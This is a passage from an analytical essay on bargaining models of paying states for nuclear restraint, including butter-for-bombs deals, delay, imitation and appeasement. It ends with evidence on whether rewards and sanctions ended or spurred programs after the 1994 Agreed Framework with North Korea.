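In every period, without end, two states divide something both want, such as influence over a region. The first state has no nuclear weapons but could build them. The other, the payer, would be in a weaker position if the first state did. Each period, the payer offers a share, and the first state either accepts it and holds back or starts to build, which is expensive. If the payer sees construction, it can launch a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival before it grows stronger, or it can let the rival finish. Once the first state has the weapons, it can insist on a larger share in every later period.

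*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that a state will not build, even without concessions, if the payer would go to war over construction or if building costs more than the weapons would bring in. Otherwise, the payer offers concessions worth about as much as the program, and the other state accepts them immediately. Spaniel's basic model therefore does not support the delay claim, although Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have since modeled why some deals come early in a program and others late.

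No court enforces the bargain, but the payer keeps paying because the other state would build weapons if the payments stopped. That state holds back because the payments leave it as well off as building the weapons would, after accounting for their cost. Both can gain because avoiding the weapons program spares each of them its costs, and they can share the savings.

### A simplified illustration

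This example uses invented numbers and leaves out much of Spaniel's model. Suppose the disputed benefit is worth 1 in each period. A state with no option to build would get 0.3 of it, and a state that had built would get *s* = 0.6. Building has a one-time cost of *k* = 1.8. Both sides value a gain in the next period at *d* = 0.9 of the same gain now, so an income of 0.1 in every period, starting today, is worth 1 in total.

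A state that starts building keeps its share for the current period, pays 1.8, and gets 0.6 from the next period on. If it holds back, it gets the payer's offer in every period. It receives the current offer in both cases, so its choice depends on the later periods. Spread over all of those, the building cost comes to *k*(1 − *d*)/*d*, or 0.2 a period. The state therefore holds back if its share is at least

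*s* − *k*(1 − *d*)/*d* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

At that share, holding back forever is worth 4.0 to the state. Building is worth 0.4 now, minus 1.8, plus 5.4 for all later periods. That total is also 4.0, so the state gains nothing by building. If the payer permanently cut the share to 0.3, holding back would be worth only 3.0 and building would be worth 3.9. The payer doesn't cut the share because it knows the state would then do better by building.

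The payer keeps 0.6 a period under the deal. If it refused to pay, it would keep 0.7 while the other state was building and 0.4 in every period after that state had nuclear weapons. Paying is worth 6.0 in total, and refusing is worth 4.3. If the other state had never had the option to build, the payer would have kept 0.7 in every period, so it pays 0.1 a period only because the option exists.

| Cost of building | Share needed to prevent it | Payer's saving compared with a nuclear rival | Extra share the state gets for having the option |
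|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.7 or more | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The payment the state needs also depends on how patient it is. If *d* were 0.95, it would need slightly more than 0.5, because an upfront cost deters a patient government less when the benefits last a long time.

### Renting the horse

Repeated payment can be the agreement working as designed. In the illustration, the payer buys restraint for one period at a time, so the other state does not break its word by expecting the next payment when it falls due. Gates's complaint about buying the same horse twice does not apply here, because each payment covers a new period.

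A second payment of 0.4 for a second period of restraint is therefore not evidence that rewarding restraint invites repeated brinkmanship. A demand for 0.5 from a state that has been paid in full could be evidence, unless the state has since found a cheaper way to build, which would make its restraint worth more.

Critics can still object to paying a state 0.1 in every period, a stream worth 1.0, for not building. This is an economic rent, income that comes from holding an asset rather than from producing anything, and the asset is latency. According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018), American intelligence noticed in 1975 that a handful of allies (Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea) had at various times tried to collect this rent, using the prospect of their own nuclear weapons to demand things from Washington, including more military help. In *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe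 2023), fewer states won concessions from a superpower this way than tried and failed.

Spaniel's model assumes the state already has the option to build. If a government could acquire that option for less than 1.0, the rent would give it a reason to do so, as the imitation claim suggests.

### How the bargain fails

If butter-for-bombs deals are so often available, it is harder to understand why any state builds nuclear weapons. Spaniel accepts this in *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a summary on his teaching website, Game Theory 101, and concludes that explaining proliferation means explaining why bargaining failed.

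Cheap building is one reason the bargain can fail. In the table, the payer's saving shrinks as the cost of building falls and disappears when building is free, because the payer would then have to hand over everything that a nuclear rival could take. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that a government with the cheapest possible route to a bomb would gain so much bargaining power that its rival would lose interest in paying and might attack instead. A state can therefore profit from not building only if it could afford to build but would find building unattractive.

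A state also can't get paid for restraint if the payer would go to war to stop it from building weapons. Suppose war would leave the payer with the equivalent of 0.35 a period. Living with a nuclear rival is worth 0.4 to the payer, so it would not attack, and the other state can get paid not to build. But if weapons would bring the other state 0.8, the payer would keep only 0.2 and would rather fight. Knowing this, the other state would not build even without payment, so it would get none. A state is therefore rewarded for restraint only when weapons would benefit it enough to be worth building, but not enough to provoke a war.

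Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, cite official estimates that a war in Korea in 1994 would have killed or wounded 52,000 American troops, caused 490,000 South Korean military casualties, and cost $61 billion. They argue that these expected losses made the Agreed Framework the better choice. The prospect of heavy losses does not always lead to a payment, however. Benson and Wen also describe how the Kennedy administration considered bombing China's nuclear plants and explored doing it jointly with the Soviet Union. The United States eventually decided that the drawbacks of an attack were too great and that it could tolerate a nuclear China.

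A threat of war that is not credible today can still prevent a deal if it will become credible later. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) models a payer that cannot credibly attack now, perhaps because it has just fought another war, but will be able to once it recovers. After that, the payer will have no reason to pay the other state if it has not yet built, so the other state builds at once.

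The same difficulty arises if the state expects to lose its ability to build. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) described a payer that would like to promise concessions far into the future but will break the promise once the other state can no longer respond by building. This is a problem for anyone who wants a rollback rather than just a freeze. Gilinsky complained that North Korea was keeping the negative, meaning its ability to build, but in Spaniel's account that ability is why the payer keeps paying. A state that dismantled enough to raise its building cost from 1.8 to 2.7 would lose its 0.1 a period and, unless something else secured its income, would want the full 1.0 in exchange. On Lawrence's theory, the reactors were meant to secure that income once the plutonium was gone.

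### When the payer cannot see

Spaniel's basic model also assumes that the payer sees construction as soon as it starts. In practice, a payer may not know what the other state has built or how easily it could build more. The 2016 talk concluded that the payer's best offer may then leave some chance that the state builds anyway.

Suppose, in the illustration, that the payer does not know whether building would cost the other state 1.8 or 0.9, and must choose one offer and keep to it. An offer of 0.5 satisfies the state in both cases and is worth 5.0 to the payer. An offer of 0.4 is worth 6.0 if building costs 1.8, but only 4.2 if it costs 0.9, because the state then builds. The smaller offer has the higher expected value unless the chance of the lower cost exceeds about 56 percent. A payer could therefore bargain sensibly and still face a bomb, even though the other state never took full payment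 and then cheated.

Hidden construction can also undermine the bargain, because the payer cannot attack a plant it has not found and may go on paying a state that is already building. If building is cheap and easy to hide, the payer has little reason to believe any promise of restraint. Spaniel argues that states sometimes gain from making their own nuclear options more costly. In the illustration, a higher cost only lowers the payment the state receives, so the gain must come from making possible a deal that would not otherwise happen.

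Benson and Wen assume that the payer cannot see whether the other government has armed and does not know how badly it wants weapons. The payer can attack, or it can make an offer in return for disarmament under inspection. If a government planned to arm and sell its weapons, and expected an offer large enough to buy them, it could save the cost of arming and collect the payment with nothing to hand over. But a payer that expected it not to arm would offer nothing. Arming for certain in order to extort is therefore never a stable strategy in their model, and governments can win offers only if the payer is unsure whether they have armed.

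In one example, the payer loses 0.3 by attacking an armed government and 0.1 by attacking an unarmed one, and there is an even chance that the government is strongly motivated. If weapons are worth 0.2 to a motivated government, and would harm the payer enough, the payer sometimes offers 0.2 and sometimes attacks. The government is armed half the time.

Benson and Wen think North Korea before its 2006 test fits this pattern, because it alternated between threats and cooperation and received a series of offers. India was also ambiguous about its program in the 1990s, when American intelligence thought it had material for 20 to 25 weapons, yet the United States apparently offered it nothing. They explain the difference by arguing that India wanted weapons more than North Korea did and worried Washington less. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how much a government wants a weapon, so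 the model could fit many different histories. The model also ends after a single offer, so it cannot test whether rewarding restraint leads to repeated brinkmanship. It mainly shows that extortion is harder than critics assume, but also that poor governments have a reason to be vague about their programs.

### A stream or a lump sum

In the illustration, the extra 0.1 a period that secures restraint is worth 1.0 today. If the payer instead handed over the full 1.0 at the start, the state would take the money and build. After that payment, it would get only 0.3 a period for holding back, and the money it already had would not affect its choice. Including the lump sum, holding back would be worth 4.0 in total and building 4.9.

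Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach a similar result for threats in general. In their model, the threatener cannot make a binding promise to carry out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to drop it if the victim pays. If the threatener would profit from carrying out the threat and everyone knows when the relationship will end, payments cannot prevent the threatened act. In the last round, the threatener would act even if paid, because there are no later payments to lose, so the victim will not pay. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. If the relationship has no fixed end, the victim can prevent the act with a stream of payments, because the threatener would lose the remaining payments by acting.

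A deal with a known final payment is therefore fragile. Under the Agreed Framework, oil shipments to North Korea were to end when the first reactor started, though imported reactor fuel could then have become the next continuing benefit.

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) model a weaker country that pays a potential aggressor, which can start a war at any moment. The payments may improve the aggressor's chances in a later war, so that each concession leads to a larger demand, much as critics fear. Schwarz and Sonin prove that a stream of payments can still keep the peace, provided that each side values an extra unit of wealth the same however much it already has. In one of their examples, war would bring the aggressor 1 per period if it had never been paid and more if it had. The payments rise and level off at about 1.62 per period. Rising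 payments can therefore be part of a stable agreement, which complicates the test for the repetition claim.

The bargain can break down if losses hurt the victim more as it grows poorer and gains matter less to the aggressor as it grows richer. In the paper's counterexample, war would always give the aggressor 2 more per period than it currently receives. If both sides value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, the payment has to grow by about 0.64 per period forever, so the victim would rather fight immediately. In nuclear bargaining, cash that a government can spend on centrifuges comes closer to this case than fuel oil does, although oil also frees money for other uses.

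A payer may also weaken the bargain by gradually offering less. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023), a preliminary paper, models one side making repeated offers without knowing how good the other's alternatives are. Each acceptance is evidence that the recipient would accept less. If small, temporary shocks that the payer cannot fully observe also affect the recipient's choices, the offers may get worse until the recipient quits. An outsider who saw only the bargain end might blame the recipient.

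### Threats that nobody would carry out

Shavell and Spier also find that a threat extracts nothing if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. In the last row of the table, for example, a state that would lose by building gets nothing for holding back. If this always held, it would severely limit extortion, and a government with a useless reactor could not get paid to close it.

Schwarz and Sonin show how brinkmanship weakens that limit. In their model, the aggressor can take a visible step that might start a war but probably will not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the aggressor would lose 10 a period from war and gains 1 a period from payments. Nobody would believe a threat to start the war outright. But a step with a 5 percent chance of causing war has an expected loss of 0.5, and an expected gain of 0.95 if it restores the payments. The aggressor would take the step, and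 a victim that expects this will pay to prevent it. In some outcomes of the model, the victim hands over almost as much as it would lose in the war.

Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about a planned French invasion of England. Publishing them all would have embarrassed Louis XV but also ruined d'Eon, so the French court dismissed his demands. He then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and hints. France let him stay in London and gave him an allowance.

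A government with a nuclear program can take many steps that may each raise the risk of war without making it likely, such as expelling an inspector, refueling a reactor or announcing a missile launch. A state that would not gain by finishing a bomb might still gain by appearing to move toward one. Spaniel's conclusion that expensive programs win no concessions therefore depends on excluding such moves.

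In the model, crises can also recur. In one outcome, the victim stops paying for a month each year, the aggressor takes the risky step, and payments resume. This cycle resembles what Gates described and can continue indefinitely, even though steady payments would spare both sides the danger. In another outcome, the victim never pays and the aggressor never threatens, because neither expects threats to work. Schwarz and Sonin's assumptions allow all of these outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A critic who wants governments to stop paying could aim for the outcome without threats, but a victim that has been paying would first have to endure risky steps until the aggressor gave up.

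### The missing audience

These models treat each state as one person, with no Congress to change the terms after a president has agreed to them. Spaniel's basic model also treats weapons mainly as a means of getting better terms. If weapons were worth another 0.2 a period to the state being paid, as protection or prestige, the payment it required would rise to 0.6, and the payer would gain nothing from a deal. North Korea in 2026 looks more like this case than like the original illustration.

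The models' most serious omission for the wider objection is that they include only two players, so they cannot test the claim that paying one state encourages others to imitate it. In the illustration, paying one state saves the payer 0.2 a period compared with facing a nuclear rival. If the deal led other states to acquire the same option, each would cost the payer another 0.1 a period, and two of them would cancel the saving. But refusing to pay could also lead more states to build, because a nuclear rival might frighten its neighbors into doing so.

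Paying one state encourages others to imitate it when the payment reveals something new about the payer, for example that it fears a bomb more than it had admitted. If everyone already knew the payer's costs and fears, another state could calculate its own price without seeing anyone get paid, and it would learn nothing new from the first deal. The presence of onlookers therefore would not automatically prove the critics right. But a payer worried about revealing its fears might refuse a deal that would be worthwhile if only one other state existed.

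## When the prospect of payment makes states build first

In Spaniel's basic butter-for-bombs model, the payer makes an adequate offer immediately and the other state accepts it, so neither gains by waiting. Bas and Coe's *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) models when two governments can make a deal to stop a nuclear program, and reaches a different result. In their model, as in the delay claim, a state refuses an early deal and keeps building if it expects a more generous offer once its program is advanced.

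### Early deals and late deals

In Bas and Coe's theory, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. Spaniel found almost the opposite, probably because his payer sees construction as soon as it starts, so a believable threat of war prevents construction without any payment. In earlier work, Bas and Coe assumed the payer sees the program only imperfectly, so a government may gamble on building unnoticed, and the payer may attack on suspicion. Both sides can gain from a deal that removes those risks.

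Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when the payer believes the program is close to success, but not in between. The penalties for cheating help explain why. Only sanctions back an early deal, but they may be enough, because a government that cheats then still has years of work ahead. A government that cheats near the end could soon have a bomb, which gives the payer good reason to attack at once, and that threat backs a late deal. Halfway through, cheating may be too tempting for sanctions to prevent, while the bomb is still too distant to make the threat of attack believable.

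A late deal has to be more generous, even though the penalty for breaking it is harsher, because the state has already paid for much of the work and has a more valuable program to surrender. This makes the delay claim harder to test, since generous late terms may only reflect how much the state is giving up. But if the state foresaw those terms, it had a reason to refuse the early deal, whether or not it wanted a bomb.

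Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), had already described this temptation. It includes a model, written with Bas, in which the chance of a "better deal" after some progress on a weapons program can undermine a nonproliferation agreement. Coe and Bas concluded that some states may invest in a program as much for the better deal as for the weapons. Coe, who had worked in the American defense community, thought existing models were too simple to explain the United States' long, up-and-down dealings with Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

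Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programs supports the predictions of the 2018 theory. That is some evidence for the delay claim, but other explanations would produce similar timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) notes that foreign pressure or technical trouble can force a government that really wants the bomb to make a deal. Such a government would also refuse early offers and settle late, without ever having planned to sell. Distinguishing it from a government that did plan to sell requires evidence of what leaders expected when they refused.

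### What waiting is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the choice works. A state can settle now for a deal worth 10. If it keeps building, it has a 0.6 chance of reaching a late deal worth 30. It values that future deal at 0.8 of what the same deal would be worth today, and it expects sanctions and other risks to cost it 3 in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 11.4.

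That is more than 10, so the state builds. If the late deal were worth only 25, waiting would be worth 9, and the state would settle.

| Change to the original numbers | Value of waiting | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | Builds |
| The late deal is worth 25 | 9.0 | Settles |
| The chance of a late deal is 0.5 | 9.0 | Settles |
| Sanctions and risks cost 5 | 9.4 | Settles |
| The late deal is worth 25, but the state values it at 0.9 of a deal today | 10.5 | Builds |
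| The late deal is worth 25, and the state also has a 0.1 chance of finishing a bomb worth 40 | 12.2 | Builds |

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting becomes worthwhile when the late deal is worth about 27, so a late deal can be more than two and a half times as generous as an early one and still not be worth waiting for. To support the delay claim, critics who point out that a government got more by holding out also have to account for the sanctions it endured and the chance that it would end up with nothing. In the original example, four in ten states that hold out never reach a deal.

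The payer may be unable to commit to a smaller late deal. Suppose that by the late stage the state will accept nothing below 30, and that a war would cost the payer 50. Even a payer that had vowed never to pay more than 25 would then pay 30 rather than fight. The state can work this out in advance, so it will ignore the vow.

Raising the early deal would also work. The state would prefer an early offer of 12 to waiting, and a farsighted payer would make that offer because 12 is much less than the 30 it might owe later. But a government facing an election in two years may care less about the future than the state it is bargaining with. If it values a later payment at only 0.6 of the same payment today, the late deal would cost it an expected 0.6 × 0.6 × 30, or 10.8, while the smallest early deal the state would accept costs 11.4. If the payer counts only the payments, both governments prefer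 to wait, although waiting is more dangerous.

Coe points out that military strength has mixed effects. If the United States found a cheaper way to fight a preventive war, other states would have less reason to start programs, but the United States would also have less reason to offer them anything. In the illustration, suppose that cheaper war cuts the chance of a late deal to 0.5 and its value to 25. Waiting for that deal is then worth only 7, but if the payer feels safe enough to cut its early offer from 10 to 6, the state still builds.

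Bas and Coe (2016) find in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* that efforts to slow a program or watch it more closely may also encourage proliferation. In their model, a government watches a rival's program and, without a deal, attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. One possible reason for the finding is that a well-informed government is less likely to attack by mistake, which makes the early years of a program safer. If this lowered the cost of waiting in the illustration from 3 to 1, even a late deal of 25 would be worth 11 to the state, enough to make it build.

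Inspections do not remove the incentive to extort either. Benson and Wen (2012) compare a world where governments can arm secretly with one where inspectors can verify what they have done. Inspections make peace and nonproliferation more likely in most circumstances. But a government under inspection can still get every gain from extortion that secrecy would allow. It can profit from a visible program as long as the payer wants it closed.

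### The chain store's reputation

The delay claim concerns one state and its own future. Imitation requires other states to be watching, and economists have studied a similar problem in which a chain store's competitors watch one another.

The economist Reinhard Selten described the puzzle in 1978. In his example, a chain has stores in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. The chain threatens a price war against any that do, although a price war would cost it more than sharing the town. In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it will share. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there cannot deter the last competitor, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten called this a paradox because a real chain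 would surely fight the first few.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the paradox by making the competitors unsure about the chain. In their models, there is a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it would rather fight a price war than share the market. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because competitors will continue to think it might be tough. If it lets one competitor in without a fight, it reveals that it is ordinary, and all the remaining competitors enter.

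This is the most rigorous version of the imitation argument. It replaces Rosett's analogy of candy and kicking children with an account of what other governments learn from watching. On this account, a government that pays North Korea loses more than the price of the oil, because it also reveals that it would rather pay than fight.

### Buying off one challenger

The chain in these models can fight any number of price wars, but governments have limited soldiers and money. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) adds that limit and finds that it can reverse the models' conclusion. The paper defines appeasement as making one-sided concessions in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict, without assuming that the concessions will reform the aggressor. A government makes them to save enough strength to deter everyone else.

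His model has a central state and two challengers. Each challenger in turn complies with the central state's demand or defies it. In an example with invented numbers, a challenger that complies transfers 12 to the central state. If it defies the demand, the central state can either accept this, in which case nothing changes hands, or fight, which costs each side 10. A strong central state wins the 12 by fighting, and a weak one wins nothing. The challengers do not know whether the central state is strong, but they put the chance at 60 percent.

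Without resource limits, even a weak state should fight the first challenger. The second challenger then still believes there is a 60 percent chance that the state is strong. If it expects only a strong state to fight again, it would lose 0.6 × 22, or 13.2, on average by defying the state and 12 by complying, so it complies. The weak state loses 10 in the first round and gains 12 in the second.

Now suppose that one fight depletes the central state so much that even a strong one could win only 6 from a second fight, which would still cost 10. It would not fight again, and the second challenger knows this. Fighting the first challenger to show resolve would therefore encourage the second to attack instead of deterring it. If the central state lets the first challenger go, it keeps its full strength. Strong and weak states would both make this concession, so the second challenger learns nothing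 from it and complies.

| Central state | Total if it fights the first challenger | Total if it lets the first challenger go |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, unlimited resources | 14 | 2 |
| Weak, unlimited resources | 2 | 0 |
| Strong, limited resources | 2 | 12 |
| Weak, limited resources | −10 | 12 |

Appeasement works here only because the central state already has a good reputation. If the second challenger saw a 50 percent chance that the state was strong, it would lose an average of 11 by defying the state's demand, and it would defy even after a concession to the first challenger. A government that others already consider weak cannot protect itself by appeasing. For some values of the stakes and costs, fighting and conceding can both be stable policies, and Treisman accepts that the theory cannot predict which one a government will follow. The outcome depends on what observers would think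 if the government did something unexpected.

His historical examples are Britain and Spain. Between 1895 and 1902, Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan border, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. It had up to 300,000 troops in South Africa at the height of the Boer War, and it regarded France and Russia as its serious rivals. According to the usual account of reputation, the first of these concessions should have encouraged France. But when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilized its navy and France backed down.

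Spain under Philip IV fought to protect its reputation, but this backfired. After it intervened in a succession dispute in Mantua, in northern Italy, it had less money for its war against the Dutch. Funding for its army in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630.

Treisman says that these histories show his model's relevance but do not test it. He chose two cases that fit, and Spain also suffered from plague and economic depression. Still, the histories count against the belief that any concession brings a rush of new challengers. They also differ from payment for nuclear restraint, because the United States did not start a border dispute to get concessions from Britain for ending it.

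Treisman applies the argument to North Korea. He writes that if the United States appeased a North Korea that had acquired nuclear weapons, this might send many dangerous messages, but it would not show that Washington lacked the resolve to fight countries without them. Even a very determined government might avoid a nuclear war, so observers learn little about its resolve when it does. This answers the fear that America will look weak everywhere, but the imitation claim still holds, because an observer can acquire the same weapons and join the group that Washington prefers not to fight. Treisman's challengers differ in how much fighting would hurt them, but they cannot make a fight more harmful to the central state, as a country can by developing nuclear weapons.

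A payer may also be able to disguise a concession. *Goliath's Curse* (2010), an article on why powerful states' threats fail, argues that a challenger can compensate its target for the reputational damage of giving in, either with a side payment or by demanding less. A government that wants payment for closing a nuclear site has a similar reason to help the payer save face. North Korea may have done so at Kumchang-ri when it accepted food aid instead of cash. Washington insisted that the aid was not a payment, but American critics easily recognized it as one. A disguise that worked would also make imitation less likely, since other governments cannot copy a sale that they do not recognize.

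### When imitation outweighs the deal

Payment may still be the better policy even if it encourages some imitation. Suppose a deal is worth 80 to the payer after subtracting its price, ten other states are watching, and each new program would do 40 in damage to the payer. If the deal raises each state's chance of starting a program by *x*, the expected damage is 10 × 40 × *x*. Payment is a mistake only if that exceeds 80, which happens when *x* is greater than 0.2.

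An increase of 0.2 in each of ten states means two additional programs on average. A deal that failed the test by a wide margin would therefore tend to leave visible evidence, although secret programs might take years to be discovered.

The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If only three of the ten states could realistically build, the deal would be a mistake only if it raised each one's chance of building by more than 0.67. If all ten could build and the payer lost 100 from each new program, an increase above 0.08 would be enough. James Miller proposes buying off the imitators. If the payer could reliably end each new program for 15 instead of losing 40, the break-even point would rise to about 0.53. But other states would see those payments too, and might start programs to get paid.

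The test also has to include what happens if the payer refuses. Suppose the first state would then finish its bomb, increasing the chance of a new program by 0.3 in each of three frightened neighbors. Avoiding that is worth another 36 to the payer, which raises the break-even point from 0.2 to 0.29.

Raising the early offer is one way to prevent delay, but it makes imitation worse. In the earlier illustration, the payer could stop a state from holding out by raising its early offer from 10 to 12. An observer that could start a rudimentary program for 11 would have gained nothing by selling it for 10, but it would profit at 12. The early offer has to be high enough that states stop existing programs but low enough that no state starts a program just to be paid to stop. If states can start programs cheaply, there may be no single price that does both. The payer could still offer different states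 different prices, but it would have to explain why.

### Help that backfires

An outside institution can upset a bargain that two governments would have made without it. Spaniel's *Only Here to Help?* (2018) is about international institutions whose help encourages the behavior they want to prevent. The earlier numbers for butter-for-bombs deals can show one way this might happen.

In that example, the payer is unsure whether building a bomb would cost the other state 1.8 or 0.9. If the payer puts the chance of the lower cost at 65 percent, it makes the safe offer of 0.5, which gives the payer a total of 5.0, and the other state does not build.

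Then an international agency tightens controls on exports of nuclear equipment. The higher cost rises from 1.8 to 2.7, but the cost for a state that can make its own equipment stays at 0.9. The payer can now satisfy a high-cost state by offering only 0.3, which would leave the payer with 7.0. Gambling on that offer is worth about 5.2 on average, slightly more than the safe 5.0, so the payer gambles. Because the offer is too small for a low-cost state, the tighter controls raise the chance that the state builds from zero to 65 percent.

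A group of payers can have the opposite problem. In *Funding global public goods*, Bayer and Urpelainen (2013) model donors who pay for projects with worldwide benefits. A recipient that expects the donors to create a joint fund can demand a much higher price, because donors acting together count the project's value to all of them. If closing a reactor is worth 50 to each of four governments, the recipient can ask a single government for at most 50, but it could ask a joint fund for up to 200. Bayer and Urpelainen conclude that donors can be better off committing in advance not to form a fund.

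Their result does not mean a group always pays more. In the Six-Party talks, North Korea accepted less from five governments than it had under the Agreed Framework. Some of those governments had their own demands, such as Japan's over its abducted citizens, which made it harder to agree on a generous joint offer.

Help can also make its recipient bolder. In *Less Is More?*, Spaniel and Savun (2024) study military aid to a weaker partner whose position is getting worse. Such aid can prevent a war that the partner might otherwise start before it loses more ground. In many cases, however, the partner then takes greater risks in bargaining, which makes war more likely when the two sides are unsure of each other's strength or resolve. A payer that outside powers protect in this way may make smaller offers and accept a higher risk that the other state will refuse them.

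### What an observer would have to believe

A government that watches a deal will imitate it, as critics describe, only if it concludes that it could make a similar one and come out ahead. Suppose a program costs the observer 10, including sanctions, and has a 0.6 chance of surviving long enough to reach a deal worth 30. Because that deal would come later, the observer values it at 0.8 of a deal today. If the observer trusted the payer completely, the prospect would be worth 14.4. If it sees only an even chance that the payer will make the deal and keep it, the prospect is worth 7.2, which is less than the program costs, and the observer stays out. It starts a program only if it puts that chance above about 0.7, so in this example a first deal causes imitation if it raises the observer's estimate past that point.

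The observer would also have to think that the payer fears it and the state already paid for similar reasons. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes an adversary, whose few bombs could offset a stronger rival's conventional forces, from an ally, whose bombs might drag its protector into a local war. A payer might make concessions to either, but an ally learns little about its own chances from a payment to an adversary. An ally can also lose its protector's goodwill by seeking a payment of its own.

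An imitator must also get close enough to the bomb to win a generous deal without provoking an attack. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the rival holds off its attack until a bomb seems imminent, which is also when the most generous deals become available. After the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, many governments would probably think they were less likely to succeed than before.

The payer's record of keeping its promises matters most for the 0.7. CNAS, a research group in Washington, argued in 2019 that the United States had repeatedly punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programs. A state that accepted this account would expect little from a deal and would have less reason to start a program for the money. It is therefore hard to complain both that Washington rewards blackmail and that it cannot keep a bargain, because a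 worse record of delivery should make its payments less tempting to others.

Bad outcomes for states that disarmed can still spread nuclear programs by making disarmament look dangerous. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, argues that the present system "rewards proliferators and imperils adherents", and draws on Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. Libya's ruler gave up his nuclear equipment, and rebels backed by NATO air power overthrew and killed him eight years later. A government that draws its lesson from these two cases wants a weapon to keep, even if it expects no payment for stopping. Refusing to pay North Korea would not discourage such a government.

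## Whether other states copied or held out for more

By October 1994, when the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, most of the governments that had once considered nuclear weapons had already given up the idea. If many states had copied North Korea, that trend would have reversed. The claim that states held out for more depends more on individual cases.

### New programs since 1994

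Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one (16 in another version of Bleek's summary), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

Most of this activity came early. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on Bleek's dates, shows more than a dozen countries considering or pursuing weapons in the late 1970s, almost all of which later stopped. *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2023) reports that few states were still doing weapons-related work by the second half of the 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment lists six states that dropped programs or plans in the 1960s and sixteen that have given up programs or weapons since the late 1970s. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) notes that a new nuclear power has appeared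 only once every seven years on average, and that none had appeared in the previous fifteen years.

According to Our World in Data, only Syria has considered nuclear weapons in recent years, and only Iran has pursued them. Iran's program dates from the 1980s, so a deal signed in 1994 cannot have inspired it. Syria is a possible imitator, but it did not behave like a state trying to trade its program for rewards. It hid its reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and then refused to cooperate with international inspectors.

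Counts of new nuclear programs leave out old programs that speed up. Libya had sought nuclear weapons since about 1970, but it later told inspectors that in July 1995, nine months after the Agreed Framework with North Korea, it had decided to revive its nuclear work. The timing fits the claim that other states imitated North Korea, although Libya kept this work secret for years.

There are also too few cases to detect a modest effect. Suppose the expected number of new programs in the two decades after 1994 was one without the deal and two with it. If programs start independently, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 41 percent. If the deal had raised the expected number to five, that chance would be only 4 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against many imitators but weak evidence against one or two. In the earlier illustration with ten onlookers, two additional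 programs were enough to cancel the benefit of a deal.

Other causes could also have hidden some imitation. The Cold War had just ended, and the United States had been punishing new nuclear programs more consistently. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of American sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. Governments with much to lose from sanctions then had a reason never to start a program, which kept the number of programs low regardless of what North Korea was getting.

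### Do rewards end programs?

Statistical studies generally find that rewards help to end nuclear programs. In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) records the political, military and economic rewards and the economic and military punishments given to every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity. She tests six hypotheses about what leads states to stop and finds significant support for her theory. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, she believes the United States should make nuclear weapons harder to acquire and easier to give up. Her earlier dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, reports that nearly three times as many states have stopped nuclear weapons activity as have kept their programs.

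Petrovics (2018) compares policies more directly, using 8,010 observations that each cover one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. For states with active weapons programs, other than the five recognized nuclear powers, he estimates how each policy changed the odds that enrichment facilities would shrink or grow the following year. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Policy toward the state | Odds ratio for a smaller program | Odds ratio for a larger program |
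|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic engagement | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Use of force | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| General sanctions | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear sanctions | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Foreign aid | None reported | None reported |
| Military alliance | None reported | None reported |

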